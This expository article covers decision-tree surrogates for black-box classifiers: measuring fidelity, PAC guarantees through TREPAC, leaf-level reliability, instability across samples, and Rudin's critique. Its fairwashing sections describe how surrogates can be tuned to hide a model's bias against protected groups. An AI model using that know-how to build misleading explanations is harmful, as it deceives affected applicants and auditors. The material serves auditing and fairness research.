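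How hard a tree is to extract can also depend on how we define its features. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes identified pieces as black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece". A tree that tests the colour of each piece might be hard to extract from such a network, even if an equivalent tree that tests "mine" and "yours" were easy to extract.

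Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation must specify the network, the layer, the feature and the distribution of inputs. They list Boix-Adserà's theory among those that no longer hold in a setting where the hypothesis fails. For tree extraction, the relevant features are the partial paths, so evidence about days of the week or Othello pieces is only indirect.

Another problem is that Boix-Adserà's algorithm probes the network on uniform inputs even when real inputs follow another distribution. A bank's network may represent a path well for real applicants but poorly for random combinations of features that no applicant has. Boix-Adserà thinks an approximate version of the property is more natural and expects the guarantees to extend to it, but does not prove this in the paper.

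### An extension to graphs, and a direct test

*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends the theory to problems on graphs. The algorithms it considers store one bit at each vertex and update it over several rounds, using a small decision tree that can read other bits and the graph's edges. The method extracts this tree and returns a graph neural network, a model that repeats the same kind of update.

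Such an algorithm can be simple even when a single tree for the whole computation would be enormous. One example is deciding whether a path of at most two edges joins two given vertices. If there are 20 other vertices, there is one possible two-edge route through each, and it exists only if both edges do. These routes have the same structure as the bank's 20 separate two-condition rules, so an exact tree needs more than a million leaves. Extracting the update tree avoids writing out the large tree, but is efficient only when the number of vertices and rounds is fixed and the update trees are shallow.

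Le and Weber also tested directly whether trained networks have the version of the property that their theorem requires. They trained residual networks on graphs with six vertices and six rounds of updates, then fitted linear probes for the partial paths of the true update trees. With no limit on the weights, the average squared error on new inputs was between 0.06 and 0.33, depending on tree depth. Their theoretical algorithm would reject even a path with one condition if its error were much above 0.002, so these networks do not appear to have the property to the required accuracy.

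With a strict limit on the weights, the errors rose to between 0.22 and 1.94. If the targets are 0 and 1, setting every weight to zero would give an error of at most 1. The largest errors suggest that the fitting procedure worked badly, so we cannot conclude much about the networks from them.

A simplified version of the full method was between 63% and 91% accurate. In one setting at depth two, the search probed all 1,734 possible paths, but accuracy was 76%, compared with 100% for the original network. Since the search missed no paths, the errors must have arisen when the program selected paths and assembled the trees.

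*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) studies sparse mixtures of experts rather than trees. These models use only a few of their many small networks for each input. The paper reports that they can approximate certain layers of a language model well on the activations the model produces, but not on random Gaussian activations.

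## Measuring how closely a surrogate agrees

None of the methods described so far finds a small, close surrogate for every classifier. But if we can query the classifier, we can measure the fidelity of any surrogate, however it was obtained, by comparing the two on fresh random inputs.

### A test on fresh inputs

Suppose the tree and the classifier disagree with some unknown probability p. We draw m inputs independently from the distribution we care about, query the classifier on each, and record the share p̂ on which the two disagree. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to fall from its expected value, gives

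Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 18,445 inputs. The bank can then state its surrogate's fidelity to within one percentage point, using a procedure that fails at most 5% of the time. The required number of inputs does not depend on the number of features or the size of the tree.

If the two never disagree during the test, far fewer inputs are enough. When p is above ε, the chance of seeing no disagreement in m inputs is, as before, less than e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

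m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε,

or 300 inputs for the same values. A disagreement or two need not ruin the test. By an exact binomial calculation, 473 inputs with at most one disagreement, or 628 with at most two, also show with 95% confidence that the error is at most 1%. The bank has to settle on one of these plans before it starts.

Measuring a tree's fidelity takes much less data than finding a good tree. For the lender with 100 features, 679 inputs are enough to measure one tree's fidelity to within 1/16 with 99% confidence, whereas the earlier calculation gave about 222,000 inputs for finding a nearly best tree with 64 leaves.

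The inputs must be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to grow or choose the tree. The exclusive-or tree grown from two inputs had a fidelity of 100% on those two and 50% over the feature space. Ten fresh uniform inputs would include at least one where the tree and the classifier disagree with probability 99.9%. If the bank tests ten trees on the same inputs and publishes the best, it should divide δ by ten, which raises the required number of inputs from 18,445 to 29,958 in the first case and from 300 to 530 in the second.

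Many published fidelity figures come from much smaller tests. With 303 inputs, the number of patients in Trepan's heart disease data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 7.8 percentage points either way.

### Why queries cannot prove an exact match

This kind of test can show that disagreements are rare, but it cannot rule them out. Suppose the bank has queried the classifier on every input except one, and the surrogate matched it every time. The bank would have seen the same answers whether the classifier agrees with the surrogate on the last input or gives it the opposite class.

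Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because both possible classifiers give the same answers and so lead to the same next query. For the lender with 30 yes/no features, proving exactness therefore takes all 1,073,741,824 queries. Choosing queries at random does not help much either. If the classifier differs from the surrogate on one randomly chosen input, a method that queries 95% of the inputs has only a 95% chance of finding it.

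If we know something about the classifier, a sample can be enough to conclude that the match is exact. Suppose we know that the classifier is equivalent to some tree of depth three, and our surrogate also has depth three. If the two trees disagree on an input, that input reaches leaves with different labels. Together, those leaves fix at most six features, so the trees disagree on at least 1/64 of all inputs. If we test 192 inputs drawn uniformly at random and find no disagreement, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the match is exact. Nobody is likely to know such a depth limit for a bank's neural network.

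Outsiders have more difficulty checking agreement if the provider releases only single decisions, each with an explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers auditors who pool these decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries they need, and finds that this number can be very large when there are many features. The number depends heavily on how local the explanations are. For example, a rule with 20 yes/no conditions covers about one in a million uniformly random inputs, so an auditor who draws inputs at random will rarely find a second one covered by the same rule. If the provider publishes the whole surrogate, anyone who can query the classifier can instead run the test with 300 inputs.

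### TREPAC: a guarantee from the training sample

We can also get a guarantee from the examples that were used to grow the tree, if there are enough of them. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, propose an algorithm for this called TREPAC. It works as follows:

1. Choose the largest permitted number of tests n, the permitted number of mistakes k and the sample size m. Draw m random inputs and query the classifier on each.
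2. Start with a single leaf and put it in a queue.
3. Take the leaf at the front of the queue and replace it with the test that leaves the least uncertainty about the class, measured as in ID3.
4. Add each of the two new leaves to the queue if it misclassifies more than k/(n + 1) of the sampled inputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tree makes at most k mistakes on the sample, the tree has n tests, or the queue is empty.

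The threshold in step 4 works because a tree with n tests has n + 1 leaves. If no leaf makes more than k/(n + 1) mistakes, the whole tree makes at most k. If the tree reaches n tests and still makes more than k mistakes, the algorithm returns it without a guarantee.

Unlike Trepan, TREPAC does not generate new inputs at each node, so it can end up choosing the lower tests in its tree from very few examples. Ozaki and colleagues think adding this step would be promising, but it would change the distribution of the examples, so their analysis would no longer apply.

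The version of the paper that Ozaki and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025 gives this sample size, where |H| is the number of trees that the algorithm could return:

m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|(k + 1)/(δεᵏ)) + k.

This argument extends the earlier one, for trees that match a whole sample, to allow k mistakes. It again multiplies a small probability by the number of trees. A test on fresh inputs doesn't need this multiplication because it evaluates only one tree, chosen in advance.

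The conference version's proof leaves out a factor, the number of ways to choose which inputs the tree gets wrong, so some of its sample sizes are too small. For trees with 18 tests and k = 15, it gives a sample size of 479 for its experiment, but an exact binomial calculation with the same count of trees gives 494. A later version restores the factor and gives 546. For k = 0, the new proof has a small error that lowers the smallest sample from 132 to 124, which is still enough in that case.

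### Four language models choosing "he" or "she"

Ozaki and colleagues tested TREPAC on two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa, language models trained to fill in missing words. Each sentence had the form "[blank] was born [period] in [place] and is a [occupation]", and the classifier's output was "he" or "she", whichever the model gave a higher probability of filling the blank. The five periods, nine places and eight occupations give 22 yes/no features but only 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 possible sentences.

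The experiments used ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, allowed 3, 6, 10 or 18 tests and 0, 5, 10 or 15 mistakes, and were each run ten times. The conference version's formula required between 132 and 479 examples. Occupation mattered most in the resulting trees. Among the common rules, "nurse" led to "she" with a frequency of 0.50, while "industrialist" (0.18), "footballer" (0.16) and "boxer" (0.12) led to "he". "Fashion designer" and "dancer" led to "she" (0.02 each). An earlier study of the same models, which extracted rules by a different method, had also found occupational gender bias.

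The rules are plausible, but the guarantee is weak evidence for them. With ε = 0.2, a tree can be wrong about up to 72 of the 360 sentences. Each occupation appears in 45 sentences, so a tree could get every sentence about nurses wrong and still meet the guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the language model's choices follow some tree of the permitted size. This assumption is strong, but it serves only to ensure that a tree with few mistakes exists. If TREPAC finds a tree with at most k mistakes, the limit on the error holds for any classifier, because the proof depends on the number of possible trees and not on the form of the classifier.

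In the experiment, the smaller trees often failed this condition. The trees needed at least ten tests to make no more than five mistakes, and 18 tests to make none. With three tests, k = 5 and 187 examples, the theorem requires the tree to get at most 2.7% of the examples wrong. Ozaki and colleagues regard their results as consistent with the theorem because the share of mistakes on the training sample was always below 20%, but that limit is much looser than the theorem's.

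### Recounting the trees

The sample sizes depend on how many trees there are, and the paper's count is wrong. It takes the number of trees with n tests to be n²², which is the number of ways to assign each of the 22 features to one of n tests. A tree does the reverse and assigns a feature to each test, which can happen in 22ⁿ ways. As in the earlier counts, we also have to include the tree's shape and the labels of its leaves. The exact number of shapes is the Catalan number C(2n, n)/(n + 1), so the total is

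Catalan(n) · 22ⁿ · 2ⁿ⁺¹.

This still counts some classifiers more than once, but overcounting doesn't invalidate an upper bound. The table shows how the recount changes the conference version's sample sizes for k = 0.

| Tests | Trees, paper's count | Trees, recount | Examples, paper | Examples, recount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁵ | 132 | 80 |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹² | 209 | 153 |
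| 10 | 1.0 × 10²² | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 265 | 253 |
| 18 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10³⁸ | 329 | 456 |

The paper's sample sizes are larger than necessary for small trees and too small for the largest ones. With 18 tests, the corrected sample size exceeds the number of possible sentences.

A simpler method is therefore to query the model on all 360 sentences, which gives the exact fidelity of any tree, without ε or δ. This would have taken about 10 to 19 minutes, since the later version's timings work out at 1.6 to 3.2 seconds per sentence. Several of the random samples had more than 360 examples, so they used more queries than the complete check would have, but still missed some sentences because of repeats.

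In the later version, Ozaki and colleagues ran the complete check. These are the average results for trees with up to ten tests, grown from 409 examples with k = 10.

| Model | Error on the training sample | Error on all 360 sentences | Sentences wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 2.0% | 5.6% | 20.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.3% | 2.7% | 9.8 |
| BERT-base | 2.2% | 4.0% | 14.5 |
| BERT-large | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.2 |

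The trees' real errors were far below the guaranteed limit of 20%, though roughly two to four times their errors on the training sample. If there had been too many sentences to check them all, testing the trees on fresh ones would still have needed fewer sentences than training on a large sample. For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a test needs 12 sentences if the tree matches the classifier on all of them, or 38 to measure the tree's fidelity to within 20 percentage points.

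### Leaves that are less reliable than the tree

Someone who reads a reason from a tree relies on one leaf, but fidelity is an average over all the leaves. Suppose 95% of the bank's applicants have incomes above 30,000. The one-test tree approves them all and refuses the other 5%. The classifier refuses some of the high earners, who make up 1% of all applicants, and approves some of the low earners, who make up 3%. The tree's overall fidelity is therefore 96%. Its "approve" leaf has a fidelity of 98.9%, but its "refuse" leaf agrees with the classifier on only 40% of the people who reach it.

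A test set large enough for the whole tree may be too small for a leaf like this. If a leaf receives 1% of inputs, about 184 of the 18,445 test inputs will reach it, and the margin of error is ten percentage points instead of one. To measure agreement in every leaf of a 64-leaf tree to within five points, with 95% confidence that all 64 estimates are that close, we need 1,570 inputs per leaf, or about 100,000 in total.

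Němeček, Pevný and Marecek (2023), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, propose judging a tree by its worst leaf. They define leaf accuracy as the lowest share of correct answers in any leaf:

A(T) = min over leaves ℓ of (correct answers in ℓ)/(inputs reaching ℓ).

One of their trees predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. A leaf for defendants under 23 with up to three prior offences predicts that they will reoffend within two years. The prediction was correct for 66.8% of these defendants in the training data but only 60% in the test data, so a reader who took it as a rule would be wrong for two in five of those in the test data. On the pol data set, two trees had similar overall accuracy, but the worst leaf was 57.1% accurate in one and 86.5% in the other.

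The better tree came from an optimisation program that maximises the accuracy of the worst leaf. On standard benchmarks, with trees of depth four and at least 50 training examples per leaf, the program raised leaf accuracy by an average of 7.09 percentage points compared with CART. But it can lower overall accuracy. On COMPAS, its trees were less than 65% accurate, while CART's were slightly under 67%.

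These figures measure agreement with the true outcomes, so they are not fidelities. But the definition also works for a surrogate if we replace the true class with the classifier's output. Vidal and Ferry note that we can reuse programs for finding optimal trees to find surrogates by making the same replacement in the training data. A bank could therefore search for the tree whose worst leaf agrees most often with the classifier.

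The paper does report one fidelity figure. To recover the lost accuracy, Němeček and colleagues attach a separate boosted-tree model to each leaf, which makes the final prediction, while the shallow tree serves as the explanation. The shallow tree agreed with the final prediction in 62.3% of cases on average. CART trees extended in the same way agreed about as often, at 63.5%. In more than a third of cases, then, the tree explains a prediction that the combined model did not make. The published version, retitled *Improving the Usefulness of Decision Trees as Explanations*, describes low-accuracy leaves as less useful to the individuals they classify.

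A surrogate can also miss how a model treats a whole group of people and still score well on average. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then planted flaws in copies of them. In some copies, they lowered the predicted odds by a factor of 2.7 for a subgroup that made up 6% to 13% of patients. An analyst's surrogate, a formula with 42 terms, had no term for such a subgroup. Yet its R² for the logistic regression models was never below 0.968, even on the flawed copies.

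Looking for faults directly worked much better. Liu and Yang gave the language model GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only the audited model's predictions, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24. But of the problems the language model reported, 1,089 could be checked, and 60% of those were false alarms. The surrogates it built had a mean R² of 0.976 across 32 models, slightly better than the analyst's 0.959, but they had a median of 128 terms and were not easy to read.

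### Which inputs count

A fidelity of 96% sounds high, but in the bank's case it is worse than it sounds. The classifier approves 97% of the applicants in the example above, so a "tree" with no tests that approves everybody has a fidelity of 97%. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, recommends comparing a surrogate with a simple reference of this kind. He defines skill as

1 − (surrogate's disagreement)/(reference's disagreement),

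which is 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for one no better than the reference, and negative for one that is worse. If we measure disagreement by the share of different labels, the one-test tree has a skill of 1 − 0.04/0.03, or about −0.33.

Burger's own measure of disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities. In one experiment, he trained a neural network on two interlocking half-moons and explained its behaviour near 50 points where it was almost undecided between the classes. For each point, he generated nearby inputs by adding random noise to both features, then fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs. The mean disagreement was 0.0536 over all the generated inputs, but about twice as high, 0.1094, over those within a distance of 0.3 from the point being explained. Average skill relative to a constant prediction fell from 0.742 to 0.258.

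The problem barely affects the overall score because only about 4.4% of the generated inputs fall that close to the point. Burger's surrogates are not trees, but any surrogate's overall disagreement is the average of its disagreements in different regions, weighted by the number of test inputs in each region.

It also matters whether the test inputs could exist. Burger generated inputs from census records in the same way, with noise scaled to each feature, and found that 72.86% of them broke a physical constraint, such as by having a negative age or negative capital gains. When the noise followed the correlations between features, the figure was 73.20%. High fidelity on a test set like this would mostly reflect agreement on people who cannot exist. Trepan draws each feature from its own observed values, which rules out negative ages but can still produce combinations that no real person has.

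Even a test on real applicants applies only to applicants like them. If no kind of applicant becomes more than c times as common as before, the surrogate's error can grow at most c-fold. For example, an error of 1% could become 10% if the applicants the surrogate gets wrong became ten times as common. The bank can check whether the error has grown by repeating the test on recent applicants.

### Fidelity and size in recent tests on random forests

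*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of replacing a forest of 500 trees with something easier to read, using 11 simulated problems and 67 real data sets. Six of the methods could handle classification. Where possible, every leaf had to contain at least 10% of the training examples, which limits a tree to ten leaves and nine tests. The table gives the sizes of the replacements for the three simulated classification problems, counting tests in trees and conditions in rules.

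| Method | What it produces | Tests or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ART | A new tree built to resemble the forest's trees | 2–5 |
| OC-CART and CTree | A tree trained on the forest's answers | 5–9 |
| inTrees | A list of rules taken from the forest's trees | 5–9 |
| RuleFit | A weighted set of rules trained on the forest's answers | 5–9 |
| MRT | The most typical tree in the forest, unpruned | 25–76 |

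On the 39 real classification data sets, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest on held-out data, followed by CTree and OC-CART. OC-CART did best on the largest data sets and CTree on those with the fewest features. Mairhöfer and colleagues summarise agreement mainly by ranks, which help in choosing a method but do not show whether even the best one agrees with the forest often enough to explain it.

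The simulated problems suggest why no method is always the most faithful. In one, the task is to identify a digit from 0 to 9 from the seven segments of a display, some of which are wrong. Trees were limited to ten leaves, barely one per digit, and the most faithful surrogate was MRT, which was exempt from the limit. When the researchers added 17 irrelevant features, the most faithful was an ordinary decision tree trained on the true digits rather than the forest's answers. On an exclusive-or problem with 20 features, RuleFit agreed best with the forest, closely followed by inTrees and ART. The greedy trees trained on the forest's answers did less well, as we would expect, because the relevant features in an exclusive-or problem are uninformative when considered one at a time.

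Mairhöfer and colleagues also compared which features each surrogate and forest used. RuleFit had high fidelity on the exclusive-or problem but used features quite differently from the forest. MRT's feature use was closest to the forest's on all three simulated classification problems, but on two of them MRT also used most of the irrelevant features.

Several trees can be more faithful than one. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) studied forests that predict numbers. They sorted a forest's 500 trees into up to ten groups and represented each group by one tree. Agreement with the forest generally improved as the number of groups rose, but a reader then has to follow up to ten trees and average their predictions. On real data, choosing an existing tree from each group usually gave higher fidelity, while building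 a new tree for each group gave fewer leaves.

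## What agreement justifies believing about an explanation

A bank that has measured its surrogate's fidelity knows how often the tree and the classifier give the same label. But a refused applicant usually has a different question, such as why the bank refused them or what would have changed its decision. The bank can read an answer off the tree, but whether that answer is also true of the classifier depends on how the two match.

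### Which statements carry over

| Statement read off the tree | Sample match | Approximate match with error ε | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: "the classifier refuses this applicant" | True for anyone in the sample | True for all but a share ε of applicants | True |
| Sufficient reason: "these values guarantee refusal" | Not secured | May have exceptions | True |
| Counterfactual: "with a higher income, the answer would have been yes" | Not secured | Not secured | True |
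| Irrelevance: "having a guarantor makes no difference" | Not secured | Limited for uniform inputs only | True |
| Computation: "the classifier checks income first" | Not secured | Not secured | Not secured |

An exact match establishes the first four because they depend only on which class each input gets. It doesn't establish the order of the tests. The bank's six-leaf tree starts with income, but other exact trees start with debts or guarantors, and the classifier itself may just count the yes answers. Even a feature that an exact tree tests may be irrelevant, if the branches below the test always give the same answers.

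A tree that approximately matches a classifier can agree with it on most labels even when none of the tree's reasons is sufficient for the classifier's decisions. The bank's one-test tree has a fidelity of 75% over the feature space, but it uses only income, and under the classifier a high income does not guarantee approval and a low income does not guarantee refusal.

A tree with higher fidelity can still give a false explanation. Suppose the lender with 30 yes/no features has a classifier that refuses only one of the billion or so possible inputs. A tree with a single leaf, "approve", matches the classifier on all the others. This tree implies that approval is guaranteed whatever the feature values are, which is strictly false because the classifier refuses that one input.

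Such reasons are better treated as rules with exceptions. If the tree disagrees with the classifier on a share ε of all applicants, a rule that covers a share c of applicants can fail for at most ε/c of those it covers. When the overall disagreement is 4%, a rule that covers 5% of applicants can fail for up to 80% of them.

Counterfactuals are particularly fragile because the smallest change that alters the tree's output only just crosses the tree's decision boundary. Suppose a classifier approves everyone who earns above 35,000, the surrogate tree approves everyone who earns above 30,000, and 2% of applicants earn between those amounts. The surrogate's fidelity is 98%. But for every applicant the tree rejects, the smallest change that would reverse the tree's decision is to earn just over 30,000, and the classifier still rejects applicants at that income.

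*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) deals with this problem by using the tree's counterfactuals as starting points. The method draws new samples near each one, evaluates them on the original problem, and searches for valid counterfactuals that need a smaller change.

When the features are yes/no and all inputs are equally common, the tree's error rate ε limits how often a feature it never tests can affect the classifier's answer. If the tree never tests for a guarantor, it gives the same label to any two inputs that differ only in that feature. Whenever the classifier gives them different labels, the tree must be wrong about one of them. So changing the feature can alter the classifier's answer for at most a share 2ε of inputs. The one-test tree reaches this limit, since its error is 25% and adding or removing a guarantor alters the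 bank's decision for half of all inputs. There is no such limit for real applicants, because the tree's mistakes may fall on inputs that almost never occur.

A small tree may also leave out a feature just because it has too few splits. In one of the simulations by Mairhöfer and colleagues, 50 of 100 features affected the outcome. A tree limited to ten leaves can test at most nine features, so it had to omit at least 41 of those 50.

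### Two trees that fit the same two inputs

Suppose we have only two inputs, 00 with label 0 and 11 with label 1. One tree tests the first feature and another tests the second, and both fit perfectly. Now suppose the first feature is high income, the second is membership in group A, which is a protected attribute, and label 1 means approval.

| High income | In group A | Classifier's label | Tree that tests income | Tree that tests group |
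|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | no | not observed | approve | refuse |
| no | yes | not observed | refuse | approve |

The two trees disagree on every input outside the sample. The refused applicant's explanation is low income under one tree and not belonging to group A under the other. As in the exclusive-or example, each tree's explanations satisfy Coherence, so checking explanations from the same tree against each other reveals nothing. ID3 cannot choose between the trees either, because both tests have an information gain of one bit. If the program breaks ties by taking the first column in the file, whether the bank appears to discriminate depends on the order of the columns.

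More data from the same population may not reveal that a surrogate uses a different feature from the classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two numerical features that always have equal values. The classifier tests whether the protected feature is at least 0, and the surrogate applies the same test to the permitted feature. The surrogate therefore has 100% fidelity and would pass a test on any number of fresh inputs from that distribution.

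We can tell the two trees apart by querying the classifier once, on a high earner outside group A. But two other classifiers also fit the sample, one that approves people with both features and one that approves people with either, so identifying the classifier takes two queries. If nobody in the population has the combinations of features we need to query, we have to use hypothetical people.

A surrogate can also wrongly suggest that a classifier uses a protected attribute. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS may depend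 only on those.

Even if we knew that the classifier tested only income, we would not know whether it was fair, because when income always coincides with group membership, a rule based on income refuses everyone outside group A.

### How 99% fidelity can fail half of a group

Suppose 98% of applicants belong to group A and all of them have high incomes. Half of the other 2% also have high incomes. The classifier approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone else. A surrogate that tests only income approves the high earners outside group A, who make up 1% of applicants and whom the classifier refuses. Its fidelity is 99%, but it gives the wrong decision for half of the people outside group A.

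A surrogate that disagrees with the classifier on a fraction ε of the population can disagree on up to ε/g of a group that makes up a share g of that population. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, guaranteeing disagreement on at most 5% of its members requires an overall fidelity of at least 99.9%.

The surrogate also makes the classifier look fairer. The classifier approves 100% of group A and nobody else, a gap of 100 percentage points. The surrogate approves half of the others, so its gap is 50 points.

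A random test of 300 applicants would include only about six people outside group A, so the bank can look for this problem by testing each group separately.

### Building a surrogate to look fair

Somebody could also create such a surrogate on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for creating a false impression that a model respects some ethical value. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, which are trees where every test has a leaf on one side. It minimises

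(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

where unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share who get the favourable class. A larger β puts more weight on looking fair.

They trained random forests on two standard data sets, one for predicting high incomes and the other reoffending. For each, they ran the program with 12 settings and produced 50 rule lists per setting. They kept only the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest, and chose the one with the highest fidelity. An auditing tool ranked the features by their influence on each model.

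| Data set | Forest's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Fidelity | Rank of the sensitive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% | Gender fell from 2nd to last |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% | Race fell from 5th to 13th |

The reoffending result is weak evidence of a practical danger, because the surrogate is wrong about a quarter of people and a simple fidelity test would expose it. The income result is more worrying, and in principle an even more faithful surrogate could hide more. To remove a gap of 0.13 between two groups, it only has to change the labels of 13% of the smaller group, which is at most 6.5% of everyone. So a surrogate with 93.5% fidelity could hide the whole gap, although a short rule list may not be able to.

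Misleading explanations of single decisions are easier to produce, because each surrogate has to match the forest's label for only one person. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women whom the forest had classified as low earners. With β = 0.9, they found for each woman a rule list that matched the forest's label for her and had no gender gap among the people most similar to her.

In 2019, testing fairwashed surrogates on new people seemed a possible way to catch them, since their fidelity was slightly lower there. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such surrogates can keep working for people they were not built to satisfy, and even for other classifiers. They concluded that detection would be difficult and suggested calculating the range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If that range is wide, one surrogate's low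 unfairness is poor evidence that the classifier is fair.

A bank can mislead applicants without telling them anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group but tells a refused applicant that they would have got the loan with double the income. If the classifier approves anyone who has a high income or belongs to group A, an applicant with neither would have been approved with either one, and the bank can truthfully give whichever explanation is less embarrassing. Publishing an exact tree would reveal both routes to approval, but publishing one explanation per applicant would not.

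### What readers conclude from a missing feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such surrogates change what people believe. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use when predicting whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. They also built three surrogates for it, each a set of if-then rules.

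In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
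| Surrogate 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are uncertain, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The surrogates had nearly the same fidelity. The students' comments suggest that they were influenced most by whether race and gender appeared. They assumed that a missing feature was irrelevant, which 98% fidelity does not justify. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

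Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a condition under which such surrogates exist. Suppose the best readable surrogate has error e, and the best model of any kind without the prohibited features disagrees with the classifier on a share r of inputs. Let a be the extra error in making a readable copy of that model when the copy must also avoid the prohibited features. Then some readable surrogate that avoids them has an error of at most

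e + 2r + a.

With e = r = 1% and a = 0.5%, this is 3.5%. The quantity r is small when other features, such as postcode, nearly reveal the prohibited ones.

Six other students could explore several explanations of the model, including ones organised by race and gender, and only one trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people are too few to establish how well this works.

A surrogate can also use different features from the classifier by accident, as RuleFit did on the exclusive-or problem in tests by Mairhöfer and colleagues.

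### Trees that change between samples

If we build the surrogate again from a new sample of the classifier's answers, we may get a different tree. This happens when two tests are almost equally good at a node. Which one the program picks then depends on chance, and every test below it may change too.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, reduce this instability by generating more inputs until the best test has a clear lead. The chance variation in the lead shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. Suppose that with 10,000 inputs the lead is half a standard error, and we want to be 90% sure of choosing the same test again, which takes a lead of 1.28 standard errors. We then need

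10,000 × (1.28/0.5)² ≈ 66,000 inputs.

If the lead were a tenth of a standard error, we would need about 1.6 million.

To measure stability, they trained one random forest on 1,000 simulated examples with five features, then built 100 surrogates for that same forest. They repeated this with limits of 10,000, 100,000 and a million generated inputs per node. All 100 trees had the same structure only with the limit of a million. Average agreement with the forest was about 95% and barely improved as the limit rose, so a fidelity test would not have revealed that the structure was unstable.

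Another experiment used real data from 836 people who had answered an 88-question survey about depression. With up to 500,000 generated inputs per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree. That tree uses at most five of a person's answers, and its predictions agree with the forest's about 90% of the time.

Counting different tree structures can exaggerate the problem. Two trees that each have 95% fidelity disagree with each other on at most 10% of inputs, and trees with different structures may be the same classifier with the tests rearranged, as McTavish and colleagues found with COMPAS. But when the trees really differ, the reason an applicant gets may depend on which sample the bank drew.

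Zhou and colleagues distinguish two uses of a tree. If the tree replaces the classifier, its tests explain its decisions even if chance determined some of the tests. If the tree is meant to explain another model, its explanations should be reproducible. Reproducibility is not enough, though, because a program that always picks income in the two-tree example gives a stable explanation that may be false.

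*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) studies the instability of trees when equally plausible training labels replace the original ones. It separates changes in the leaves' predictions from changes in the tree's structure. A surrogate has an advantage over an ordinary tree because its builder can query the classifier for as many labels as necessary. But more labels cannot break the tie between two features that always coincide.

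### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong," because a surrogate that matched the classifier perfectly could replace it. Any surrogate with less than perfect fidelity misdescribes the classifier somewhere. She adds that if a tenth of explanations are wrong and we can't tell which, we can't trust any of them.

Rudin's case is strongest when a readable model would predict just as well. She reports that, for data with meaningful features, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. For example, a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. In such cases, a surrogate adds a second model to check and provides nothing that a simple model would not.

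The claim about a tenth of explanations overstates the problem in one way, because we usually know the classifier's decision for the person who wants an explanation and can discard the tree's explanation if its label differs. But the remaining explanations can also be wrong, and the claim doesn't count those. For example, the bank's one-test tree gives the right label for six of the eight inputs and a false reason for all six.

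Her claim about perfect surrogates does not hold for every exact tree. A majority vote over 21 features has an exact tree with 705,432 leaves, which nobody could read, so the tree's perfect fidelity does not make the classifier understandable. It also does not make the original unnecessary, since a forest with 42 leaves computes the same function. The example also shows that a huge tree can represent a simple function, because "at least 11 yeses" describes this one completely.

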